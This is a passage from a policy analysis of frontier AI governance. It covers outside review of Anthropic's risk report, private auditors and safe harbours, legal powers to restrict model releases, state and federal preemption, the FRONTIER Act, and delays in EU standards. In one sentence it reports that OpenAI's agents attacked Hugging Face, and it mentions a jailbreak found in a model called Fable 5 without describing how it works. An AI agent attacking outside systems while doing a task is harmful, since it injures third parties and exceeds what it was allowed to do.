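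A factor of two was also Anthropic's threshold for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed this early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's part in that decision is unclear, but its outside review of the private report had at least made it hard for Anthropic to keep the old wording.

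METR took no fee, but its independence still had limits. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's removals could cost it access in future, which gives it some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor that needs to keep a client. After an earlier review of Anthropic in 2025, METR conceded that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game them.

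A law could fix much of this by giving evaluators a right of entry and requiring that the full report go to a regulator who must keep it secret. The public would still see only the conclusions, but an official with no stake in the company could compare them with the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena the full report. That might work once, but under a standing duty companies would know in advance who will read their data.

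The assessment also took eleven weeks, more than twice the 30 days in the June executive order. An evaluator who starts only when the developer hands over a finished model can't complete such work before the launch, so it has to begin during training. Repeat visits should be quicker, because the evaluator will already know the company's data and staff.

### Private auditors and protection from lawsuits

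Dean Ball, the former White House official who complained in June that nobody knew how to get a model approved, had already proposed a system of private auditors in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private organisations that were technically credible and independent of the industry. Each would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose an organisation, pass its audit every year, and receive a certificate.

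In return, a certified developer would get a safe harbour, meaning that victims could not sue it for harm that its customers caused by misusing a model. Ball compared developers to telephone companies, which don't have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He thought private organisations would keep up with the technology better than an agency could, and that a single powerful regulator would attract lobbying from every group with something to lose from AI.

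A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or by breaking the standard. Ball also suggested an optional limit for incidents that caused more than, say, $500 million in damage. The law could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or it could remove the protection entirely.

The safe harbour in Ball's plan would not cover a developer's own use of its models. Duball reports that OpenAI now faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. That suit could go ahead under Ball's plan because the agents were working for OpenAI, not for a customer. Certification also would not have helped Anthropic with the Commerce Department's order in June, because it protects a company from lawsuits by victims, not from government orders. To make releases predictable, lawmakers would also have to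 promise that officials will restrict a certified model only on stated grounds.

Critics of such systems worry that auditors will compete by being lenient, since a developer that expects to fail one organisation's audit can hire another. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the danger is real. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher. The researchers then randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

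Ball answers that the commission would audit the auditors. If it found an auditor negligent, for instance for ignoring violations, it could revoke that auditor's licence, and all of the auditor's clients would lose their protection. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid lenient auditors. He has pointed to a London Stock Exchange market where a company can list only if it has a private adviser. The advisers compete for business, but each must confirm that its client meets the rules and report any breaches.

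How well this works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an auditor has five clients that each pay $20 million a year, and one will leave if the auditor is strict. Being strict costs the auditor $20 million, while being lenient costs it all $100 million if the commission finds out. Based on one year's income, leniency is more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. If the auditor would also forfeit a $300 million deposit, that threshold falls to 5%. If the commission assigns auditors at random, as in Gujarat, the client can't switch to a more lenient one, so most of the temptation disappears.

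The threat of revocation may also not be credible. If one organisation certified the three largest developers, revoking its authorisation would strip all three of protection on the same day, and officials would hesitate to do that. It would be easier to suspend the organisation for new models only and give its clients time to find another auditor.

Ball wanted developers to choose between rival standards, which random assignment would also prevent. That loss is probably acceptable at the frontier, because two developers with equally dangerous models can face different demands if each auditor writes its own standard. The government could instead set one threshold and one confidence level for each danger, and let auditors compete on how well and how quickly they measure.

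Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposes the safe harbour altogether. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Haykel and Kimball argue that following federal rules should not give a developer immunity, or even a presumption in its favour, under state liability law. They also think the government must do the checking at first, because an independent market for private auditors does not yet exist. Approved private firms could take over gradually, while the government kept the power to step in. The small size of METR's team supports their view that the government should go first. But an agency that can't recruit enough experts may have to use private evaluators from the beginning, whatever order the law sets.

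### Proposals for a lawful power to restrict a model

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to require developers to get approval before a release, because American courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. They also think the law should state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company without such an entitlement might have no ground for appeal.

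Free speech law could also limit the power to block a release. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, but that the law on software is unsettled. Even if releasing a model counted as speech, they expect courts to allow an approval system with proper procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed period and the courts to rule promptly. If judges treated model releases the same way, the Constitution would require a deadline and a court hearing, which are good design anyway.

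Several groups have outlined a power to restrict releases since June. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out her version in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

| | What would keep a model off the market | Who decides | Limits on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARI** | The developer breaks clear standards, or the model poses substantial risks to public safety | One or more federal agencies that Congress names | A "fair and clearly defined procedure", with no time limit and no mention of courts. Test results would be public |
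| **Cantwell** | No independent audit has yet confirmed that the model meets federal standards | Federal experts write the standards, and independent auditors confirm compliance | Standards must be clear, transparent and measurable. Disclosure and oversight are among her principles |
| **Center for American Progress** | The model poses a risk to national security | The president or the executive branch | Temporary, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule. No number of days |

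Cantwell's rule would require every covered model to receive a favourable audit before release. This is close to licensing, except that an auditor makes the decisive finding. Developers could predict the outcome fairly well if the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote measurable standards, as she proposes. But a shortage of auditors could still delay a safe model for months.

ARI would let the government restrict a model in the most serious cases, on two grounds. The first, violation of a standard, is predictable. The second, a substantial risk to public safety, could cover almost anything, including a narrow jailbreak like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. Congress would have to define that risk as carefully as a capability threshold.

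The Center for American Progress gives the most attention to limits on the power to block a release. Its safeguards would cover models with open weights and would apply whichever legal power officials used. This matters because a new law with careful procedures would achieve little if the Commerce Department could still block a release by private letter under the export control rules.

Members of Congress had introduced at least two bills on the subject by August, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress calls both early attempts to address some of these problems and wants Congress to keep working on them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considers the Frontier Act a meaningful step forward but thinks oversight will start too late unless developers keep records as they work and truly independent people verify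 them. ARI argues that no current proposal would require a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risk. Neither bill had become law by the end of September, when Duball described Congress as at an impasse. Bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

### A sample procedure

An invented timetable shows how these measures could work together. Alder, the large developer from the earlier examples, is training a model that it hopes to release on 1 April.

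1. **1 January.** Alder tells the agency that the model may pass an alert threshold. The agency assigns a licensed auditor at random, who starts work inside the company. Alder records every test as it runs it, so it can't submit only the best of five attempts.
2. **1 March.** Alder submits the nearly finished model, all its test results and a description of its safeguards.
3. **4 March.** The agency accepts the file or lists everything that is missing. It can do this only once.
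4. **21 March.** The auditor and the government's testers send Alder their findings. Alder can reply or strengthen its safeguards.
5. **31 March.** The agency allows the release, allows it with named safeguards, or refuses it. It must state which threshold and which result decided the matter, and what change would alter the decision.
6. **10 April.** This is Alder's last day to appeal to a panel of technical experts and a judge, none of whom work for the agency. The panel must rule by 25 April, and either side can then go to a federal court.

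Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model scores 46, which is above the pass mark of 43.4, so the agency requires safeguards. Alder could appeal by showing that the agency had ignored three quarters of its test tasks. Counting all of them would raise the pass mark to 46.7, and the model would pass. The panel can settle that dispute by checking the tasks and the arithmetic, without guessing whether the model is safe in general.

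The agency may still miss its deadline. Under De Mooy's proposed default, Alder could then normally release the model. This protects developers from indefinite reviews, but it could put a dangerous model on the market because an agency was short of staff. A compromise would let Alder release the model with the safeguards the published standard requires for the auditor's results. If the standard forbids release given those results, Alder would have to wait, but it could go straight to court.

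The thresholds and dates are public before Alder spends most of its money. Every developer whose model might pass an alert threshold follows the same steps, with an auditor it did not choose. The agency publishes its decisions with the scores and reasons, withholding only test tasks and trade secrets, so outsiders can check whether a model met the standard. The deadlines bind the agency as well as the company, and appeals go to people who had no part in the first decision. If all goes well, Alder loses no sales, because the 30 days run before its planned launch. In return, it can't make major changes to the model in March without repeating some of the tests.

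Any government will also want an exception for emergencies. Officials may learn after a release that a model is helping someone prepare an attack, and they can't wait 30 days to act. A rule could let them suspend a model at once if they give the developer written reasons the same day, choose the narrowest measure that would work, and get a judge's approval for any suspension longer than 14 days. Federal judges face a similar limit when they grant a restraining order without hearing the other side. Under such a rule, the June order against Fable 5 would have expired on 26 June, five days before the model returned, unless officials had persuaded a judge that the bypass gave attackers something they couldn't get from other models.

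Even this exception would make releases less predictable. A developer can't know before training what a future official will regard as an emergency, and officials could suspend one company's model while leaving a rival's alone. Some of their evidence may be classified, so outsiders couldn't check it. A company that wins in court after two weeks can't recover the peak sales it lost unless the law makes the government pay for a mistaken suspension. Officials could renew an order every 14 days on slightly different grounds, so the law would have to require new facts each time.

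## Making state, national and foreign rules agree

A frontier developer that sells its models worldwide answers to several governments. California, New York and Illinois require safety reports, the European Union expects developers to set risk tiers and justify their releases, and US federal officials can restrict a model under export law. Even if each rule is clear, complying with one rarely counts towards complying with another. California's SB 53, for example, did not protect Fable 5 from the Commerce Department in June.

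The state and European rules cover different models. Cedar, the invented company with an unusually efficient training method, used 6 × 10^25 operations to train its model, so it is not covered by any of the three state laws, which start at 10^26. Europe's strictest duties start at 10^25, and the EU's AI Office can extend them to smaller models. Cedar would therefore have to assess risks and report incidents in Europe but not in the United States. According to May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, three models were above the American threshold and about fifteen more were above only the European one. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use.

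### One theft, several deadlines

Suppose Alder, the large developer from the earlier examples, has signed the EU's code of practice. On 1 March, it discovers that hackers have copied the weights of one of its models. On 8 March, it gets good evidence that they used the copy to attack a Belgian hospital and that the attack injured several patients. Its investigators confirm this on 12 March. By the time Alder hears of the attack, the hospital is working normally and nobody is in immediate danger.

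| Rule | What Alder must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **EU code** | A serious cybersecurity breach | 6 March, five days after Alder discovers the theft |
| **New York** | A theft of weights that led to death or injury | 11 March, 72 hours after Alder has facts for a reasonable belief |
| **EU code** | Harm to people's health | 23 March, 15 days after Alder learns of the injuries |
| **California** | A theft of weights that led to death or injury | 23 March, or 27 March if "discovery" means confirmation |

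If the hackers had never used the model, Alder would have had to tell the AI Office about the theft, but not either state. If a patient had died, the code would have allowed ten days instead of 15 to report the harm. Even specialists struggle to keep track of such details. CSIS, for example, lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois, but the state's act allows 72 hours.

Alder can meet the deadlines by sending everyone the same report by 6 March and updating it later. Predicting what the governments will do is much harder. The European Commission could order Alder to restrict or withdraw the model. The two states could sue Alder if it broke their laws, but those laws don't set a level of danger at which it must stop selling the model. The Commerce Department could demand an export licence, as it did in June. Alder could meet every deadline and still not know on 12 March whether it may keep the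 model on the market.

### How far the rules already agree

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026. Six were state bills, two from California and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Eight also call for protection of model weights, and most protect whistleblowers.

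Stricter measures mostly failed:

- California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills includes this "kill switch".
- The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy models that posed too high a risk. The final text leaves out the ban.
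- Legislators in California and New York proposed mandatory outside evaluations and then dropped them. Illinois kept them, and Michigan's unfinished bill includes them.
- SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. The newer bills leave those companies alone.

CSIS concludes that states have tested different approaches and that the modest ones, which resemble what companies already do, became law. It attributes much of the agreement between the rules to the people involved. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code, and the same few companies lobbied in each place.

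This agreement would help anyone drafting a national law, but it is mostly about procedure. New York legislators dropped a ban on some releases in amendments they negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul. CSIS itself calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator, and cites a SaferAI rating in which the best company scored only 34% for risk management maturity.

### What the differences cost

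Supporters of a single national rule say differing state laws waste money and slow American companies. For laws on catastrophic risk, the extra cost so far looks small. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, considers the transparency sections of the three state laws "substantially identical" (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). OpenAI wrote one governance framework for both California and Europe.

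Suppose compliance costs a large developer $5 million a year in the first state and $1 million in each further state, because it can reuse most of the work. If all fifty states passed such laws, it would pay $54 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These compliance costs are invented, but they would have to be many times higher to affect what such a company builds.

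Smaller companies have a better case against other kinds of state AI law. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives the example of California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size, including start-ups and open-source developers, to publish summaries of their training data. However, a national law on catastrophic risk would not remove this requirement unless it also overrode state laws on other subjects.

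The cost could grow quickly if states started setting capability thresholds, as California's November report recommends. A developer that couldn't easily sell different versions in different states would have to follow the strictest rule everywhere. It could still predict what it may release, but one state's legislature would in effect decide for the whole country. This is a stronger argument for a national rule than the current cost of filing reports.

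### Floors, ceilings and recognition

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state law, and Congress can decide how far the preemption goes. Suppose a federal law requires safeguards for every model that scores at least 50 on a test of dangerous biology, and Alder's model scores 47, with no measurement error.

Under a federal floor, states can add stricter rules. California could require safeguards for models that score 45 or higher, and Alder would need them there. Under a federal ceiling, states can't go beyond the federal requirement, so Alder could release the model nationwide without the safeguards. A ceiling makes releases more predictable, but it protects the public only as well as the federal rule does. If Congress blocked state laws without replacing them, developers would know they could release any model.

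Governments can also keep separate rules and recognise each other's work. California could accept the federal test result but set its own limit, so Alder would take the test once and compare its result of 47 with both limits. The United States and the European Union similarly rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each decides for itself which medicines to approve. SB 53 also lets California accept incident reports made under a federal rule at least as strict as its own.

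When governments recognize each other's tests, developers do not have to repeat them, but they must still meet the threshold each government sets. To make releases predictable, governments would also have to agree on how much risk to accept, or at least publish their limits.

### The fight over preemption

Congress first considered blocking state rules on a large scale in 2025. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters later offered to shorten to five years. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

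President Trump then tried to achieve much of this through an executive order of 11 December 2025, which Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with such laws could lose some federal money for high-speed internet. The order also asked federal agencies to consider national disclosure rules, and it asked White House staff to draft a law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and a few other subjects.

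An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This goes slightly too far, because an agency can override state law if Congress has given it that power. But Congress has not clearly given any agency such power over frontier models. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

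In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a short list of recommendations. It wanted a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws it considered cumbersome, according to CSIS.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more detailed plan, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In exchange, large frontier developers would have similar duties under federal law, and a licensed private organisation would audit them every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

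Readers disagreed about which laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the state frontier laws would survive, while the Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to affect those laws most. The Forum is probably right, because SB 53 and its counterparts largely regulate companies' safety decisions before deployment, which the draft counts as "development". Bullock found no earlier preemption law that used the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have little to guide them. The draft was meant to give developers one clear rule, but it could have led to years of lawsuits over which rules still applied.

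### Whether the federal offer is strong enough

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI don't stop at state lines and that a framework has to outlast changes of government. Bullock adds that federal agencies have far more experts, money and legal power than any state. His example is Musk's xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework. California can't realistically demand more, but under the June draft the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents.

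Even so, Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode too many state laws. He would accept Congress replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones if it left other state laws alone. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling" and give up child safety and civil rights laws for nothing. That is an overstatement, since the draft included audits that California and New York don't require. But Bullock also noticed that it did not clearly require companies to act on an auditor's findings.

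The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the plan and narrowing the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version. The sponsors and four more members of Congress introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They promise a single national standard for transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk in their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

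The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than the state laws in some ways. A frontier developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Birch, the invented laboratory with little revenue but very high spending, would probably soon have to publish a safety framework. The theft of Alder's weights would count as a critical safety incident on 1 March, before anyone was hurt. Cedar would remain exempt because the bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations.

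Under the bill, licensed private organisations would assess whether the largest developers' precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill itself would not specify exactly what those developers may release. Suppose a model is expected to bring $2 billion in benefits and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. An assessor who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and find the precautions adequate. One who puts it at 1 in 200 would calculate a loss of $5 billion and find them inadequate. Each organisation would also propose its own tests and methods, so two developers with equally capable models could get different results under the same national law.

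Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new rules. The bill could also leave a gap in enforcement, because large developers would have up to a year after it became law to publish their first federal framework. If it overrode state laws at once, nobody could enforce SB 53's requirement to publish a framework during that time. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until developers have to comply with the federal duty that replaces it.

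### What the new Congress could pass

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then.

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Senator Cantwell, who wants independent audits before release, would normally chair the Senate Commerce Committee. But President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks this favours light regulation over the heavier rules that some new members want. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the election but thinks a federal standard is possible.

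Trump wants preemption, which he has failed to get in other ways, and many Democrats want binding federal duties, so a narrow version of Bullock's exchange seems more likely than either a broad moratorium or a strict licensing law. If negotiations fail, developers will have to follow the laws of New York and Illinois as they take effect, and federal officials can still intervene in releases under their existing powers.

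### Agreement between countries

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, just after the United States had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that AI executives talked with Trump on the last day about what Chris Lehane of OpenAI called a global forum for AI standards.

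The forum was only an idea, but the G7 Research Group reports that the leaders agreed to share data and impartial evaluations and to develop common standards for assessing AI models. They also asked finance ministers and central banks to study how frontier models might affect the financial system. Common assessment methods would make it easier for one country to accept another's test results, but they wouldn't settle which results should stop a release. In Seoul two years earlier, 27 countries had promised to work on that question.

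Three months later, in September, the White House made joint testing harder. Britain's AI Security Institute had usually examined American models before their release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request concerned GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, which the companies launched on 22 September. British customers could apparently use the models before the institute had received its usual early access.

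A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A government can reasonably want to be the first to learn that a model could attack its own systems, and each additional tester adds a risk of leaks. But the British institute's experienced staff may find dangers that American testers miss, and the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

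The request allowed British tests later, so its drawbacks depend mainly on how long the American tests take and whether developers wait for both. If each team needs 30 days, a developer that gives both teams access at once can finish testing in a month. If the British team must wait for the Americans, the developer has to delay its launch by another month or release the model without the British results.

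## Revising the rules as AI improves

If governments agreed on a threshold and a test, they would soon have to revise both. OpenAI published its current definition of a Critical cyber model in April 2025, and Astra met it about sixteen months later. A rule can also become needlessly strict. Suppose a government requires identity checks on every customer of a model that can find a certain kind of software flaw. Once free models can find the same flaws and software makers have fixed most of them, the checks would still cost money but protect almost nobody.

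Developers plan training runs, data centres and security a year or more ahead, and they want the rules they planned for to still apply when the model is ready. They can't plan around rules that officials rewrite every few months, but officials still need to revise the rules sometimes, because rules that never change gradually stop protecting the public.

### Precise rules and general duties

A legislator can forbid driving above 55 miles an hour or forbid driving at an unreasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Kaplow compared the costs of the two approaches, calling the precise kind a rule and the vague kind a "standard". "General duty" is a clearer name for the vague kind here, because engineers use "standard" for something precise.

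Lawmakers who write a precise rule decide what it requires before anyone acts, whereas a general duty leaves that decision to a judge or regulator afterwards. Precise rules take more work to write, but general duties are harder for people to interpret and for officials to apply. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires. A precise rule is worth the extra work when the same situation recurs often, because lawmakers do that work once and everyone who follows the rule saves effort.

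Speed limits apply to millions of drivers a day, but frontier releases are few and unlike one another. Suppose a precise rule costs $30 million to write, including the development of its tests, and $1 million to apply to each release. A general duty costs $2 million to write and $3 million per release, because experts on both sides have to argue about what it requires. For *n* releases, the totals in millions are

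30 + *n* for the precise rule, and 2 + 3*n* for the general duty.

The precise rule and the general duty cost the same at 14 releases. If ten models a year come near the threshold and the rule is obsolete after one year, the general duty costs $32 million and the rule costs $40 million. If the rule lasts two years, the general duty costs $62 million and the rule costs $50 million, or $60 million if officials have to spend $10 million updating it after the first year. A precise rule can therefore be the cheaper choice even for a regulator that handles few cases a year, if it can revise the rule cheaply.

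These invented figures leave out the cost of guessing wrong about what the duty requires. If that uncertainty costs a developer another $7 million per release in delays and unnecessary safeguards, the precise rule is cheaper from the fourth release onwards. So high stakes can justify a precise rule even for rare events. But a precise rule may fail to cover a model that is dangerous in a way the rule's drafters did not foresee.

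Developers do some safety work much more often than they release models. They run the same biology tests on version after version, protect model weights every day and report incidents all year. Lawmakers could write precise rules for these tasks and add a general duty to deal with serious dangers that the rules don't mention.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, applied a general duty to a narrower problem. It banned systems that produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards against this misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or reduce it sufficiently. The duty therefore becomes stricter as the industry's methods improve, without an amendment. However, a provider can't look up how much reduction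 is sufficient.

A general duty becomes more precise if officials publish the reasons for their decisions. The first developer faces most of the uncertainty, much as the makers of pioneering medical devices did in Stern's study, but later developers can read the decision and the reasons for it.

### The late European standards

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that CEN and CENELEC, two recognised European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, and that the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight. A company that follows an officially accepted standard has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove that it broke the law. These standards cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose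 job applicants, not frontier models as such, but they are still the best available guide to how long it takes to write AI standards.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC create the committee |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
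| July 2026 | They publish the first standard, on quality management |
| October 2026 | The first standard takes legal effect |
| November 2026 | German consultation on the draft risk management standard closes |

Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the request to May 2023. The first standard became applicable 41 months later, on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It covers how a company organises its work. The risk management standard is closer to what a frontier developer would want to know, but the German standards body, DIN (2026), was still collecting comments on the draft until 11 November.

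Smith attributes the delays partly to the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standard-setting. The Commission also asked for standards on subjects that had no established good practice. A larger staff could help with reaching consensus but not with the lack of established practice, which would be at least as serious a problem for frontier models.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a faster process, in which a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the two bodies would skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. The drawback was that a company could point out a mistake and still have to follow the standard until the bodies revised it.

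Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's plan set only the latest possible start dates, December 2027 and August 2028, so companies would not have known when the duties would actually begin. Members of the committees writing the standards would also have had a reason to work slowly if they disliked the duties. Fixed dates avoid both problems, but the standards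 could still be late, and after one postponement companies have some reason to expect another.

The delay means job applicants must wait 16 months longer for protection against badly designed hiring systems. It also penalised companies that took the original date seriously, because a company that had finished preparing by July had spent money that a slower competitor could keep until 2027.

For frontier models, the EU relied on its code of practice instead. Experts drafted it in about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. Developers got guidance much sooner, but the code does not give them the presumption of conformity.

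### International standards and company frameworks

The main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published guidance on AI risk management in 2023 as ISO/IEC 23894. The OECD notes that it mirrors the clause structure of ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from 2018, and adds advice on AI. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists January 2028 as the publication date for the European version. The Commission has already decided that the aims of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the AI Act's, so it requested a separate quality management standard.

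ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares such standards with the safety frameworks of five AI companies. The standards have clear definitions and make a company justify how much risk it accepts, but they are abstract and were not written with frontier models in mind. The company frameworks name specific dangers and thresholds, but often don't explain why a threshold was chosen or how a test result translates into the likelihood of harm.

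Two projects begun in 2026 could bring these approaches together. In April, Singapore proposed an ISO/IEC standard for testing generative AI, covering benchmarks and attempts to make models misbehave (Indiplomacy, 2026). In June, INCITS, an American standards committee, started work on a framework for the risks of frontier AI, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If INCITS took as long as the Europeans did on their first standard, it would finish in November 2029, though it may well be faster because no government has to approve the result.

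Companies revise their own documents much more often. The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic took almost thirteen months to replace the first, but the last five appeared about five weeks apart on average.

Some of these revisions strengthened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve the outside experts who review its risk reports. But two months earlier, the company had dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI also loosened its policy in 2025. It had said it would not release models above "medium" risk, but the new version allowed it to release "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported.

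Companies can move this fast because each one writes, approves and follows its own document. No outsider has to agree, not even the people the document is supposed to protect. A public authority should consult more widely, but it could still revise a rule in much less than five years.

### Ways to change a rule

Officials can combine several methods of revision. Each has some cost to predictability or safety.

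| Method | Cost to predictability | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviews on fixed dates** | The rule may change at each review | A danger that appears just after a review waits for the next |
| **Thresholds based on test results instead of computing power** | A developer learns only after training whether its model is above the threshold | An outdated test can miss a dangerous model |
| **Notice before a change binds** | Very little | A known danger continues during the notice period |
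| **Emergency changes that expire** | Developers get little or no warning | Protection lapses if the permanent rule is late |
| **Protection for models already released** | Developers may not know which updates end the protection | Dangerous older models stay in use |

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year to reflect new technology, research and accepted standards, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The legislature must then act for the changes to take effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks this could work in California, which passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, but not in Congress, where an amendment can take years even when most members agree on it. The group therefore wants federal agencies to have the power to start setting standards themselves.

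How long officials take to change a rule matters as much as how often they review it. If a danger appears at a random time, the next yearly review is six months away on average. If officials then need four months to change the rule, the average delay between the danger and the new rule is ten months. Quarterly reviews would reduce that delay to five and a half months, including the four months needed to change the rule. Officials could shorten those four months by preparing likely changes in advance.

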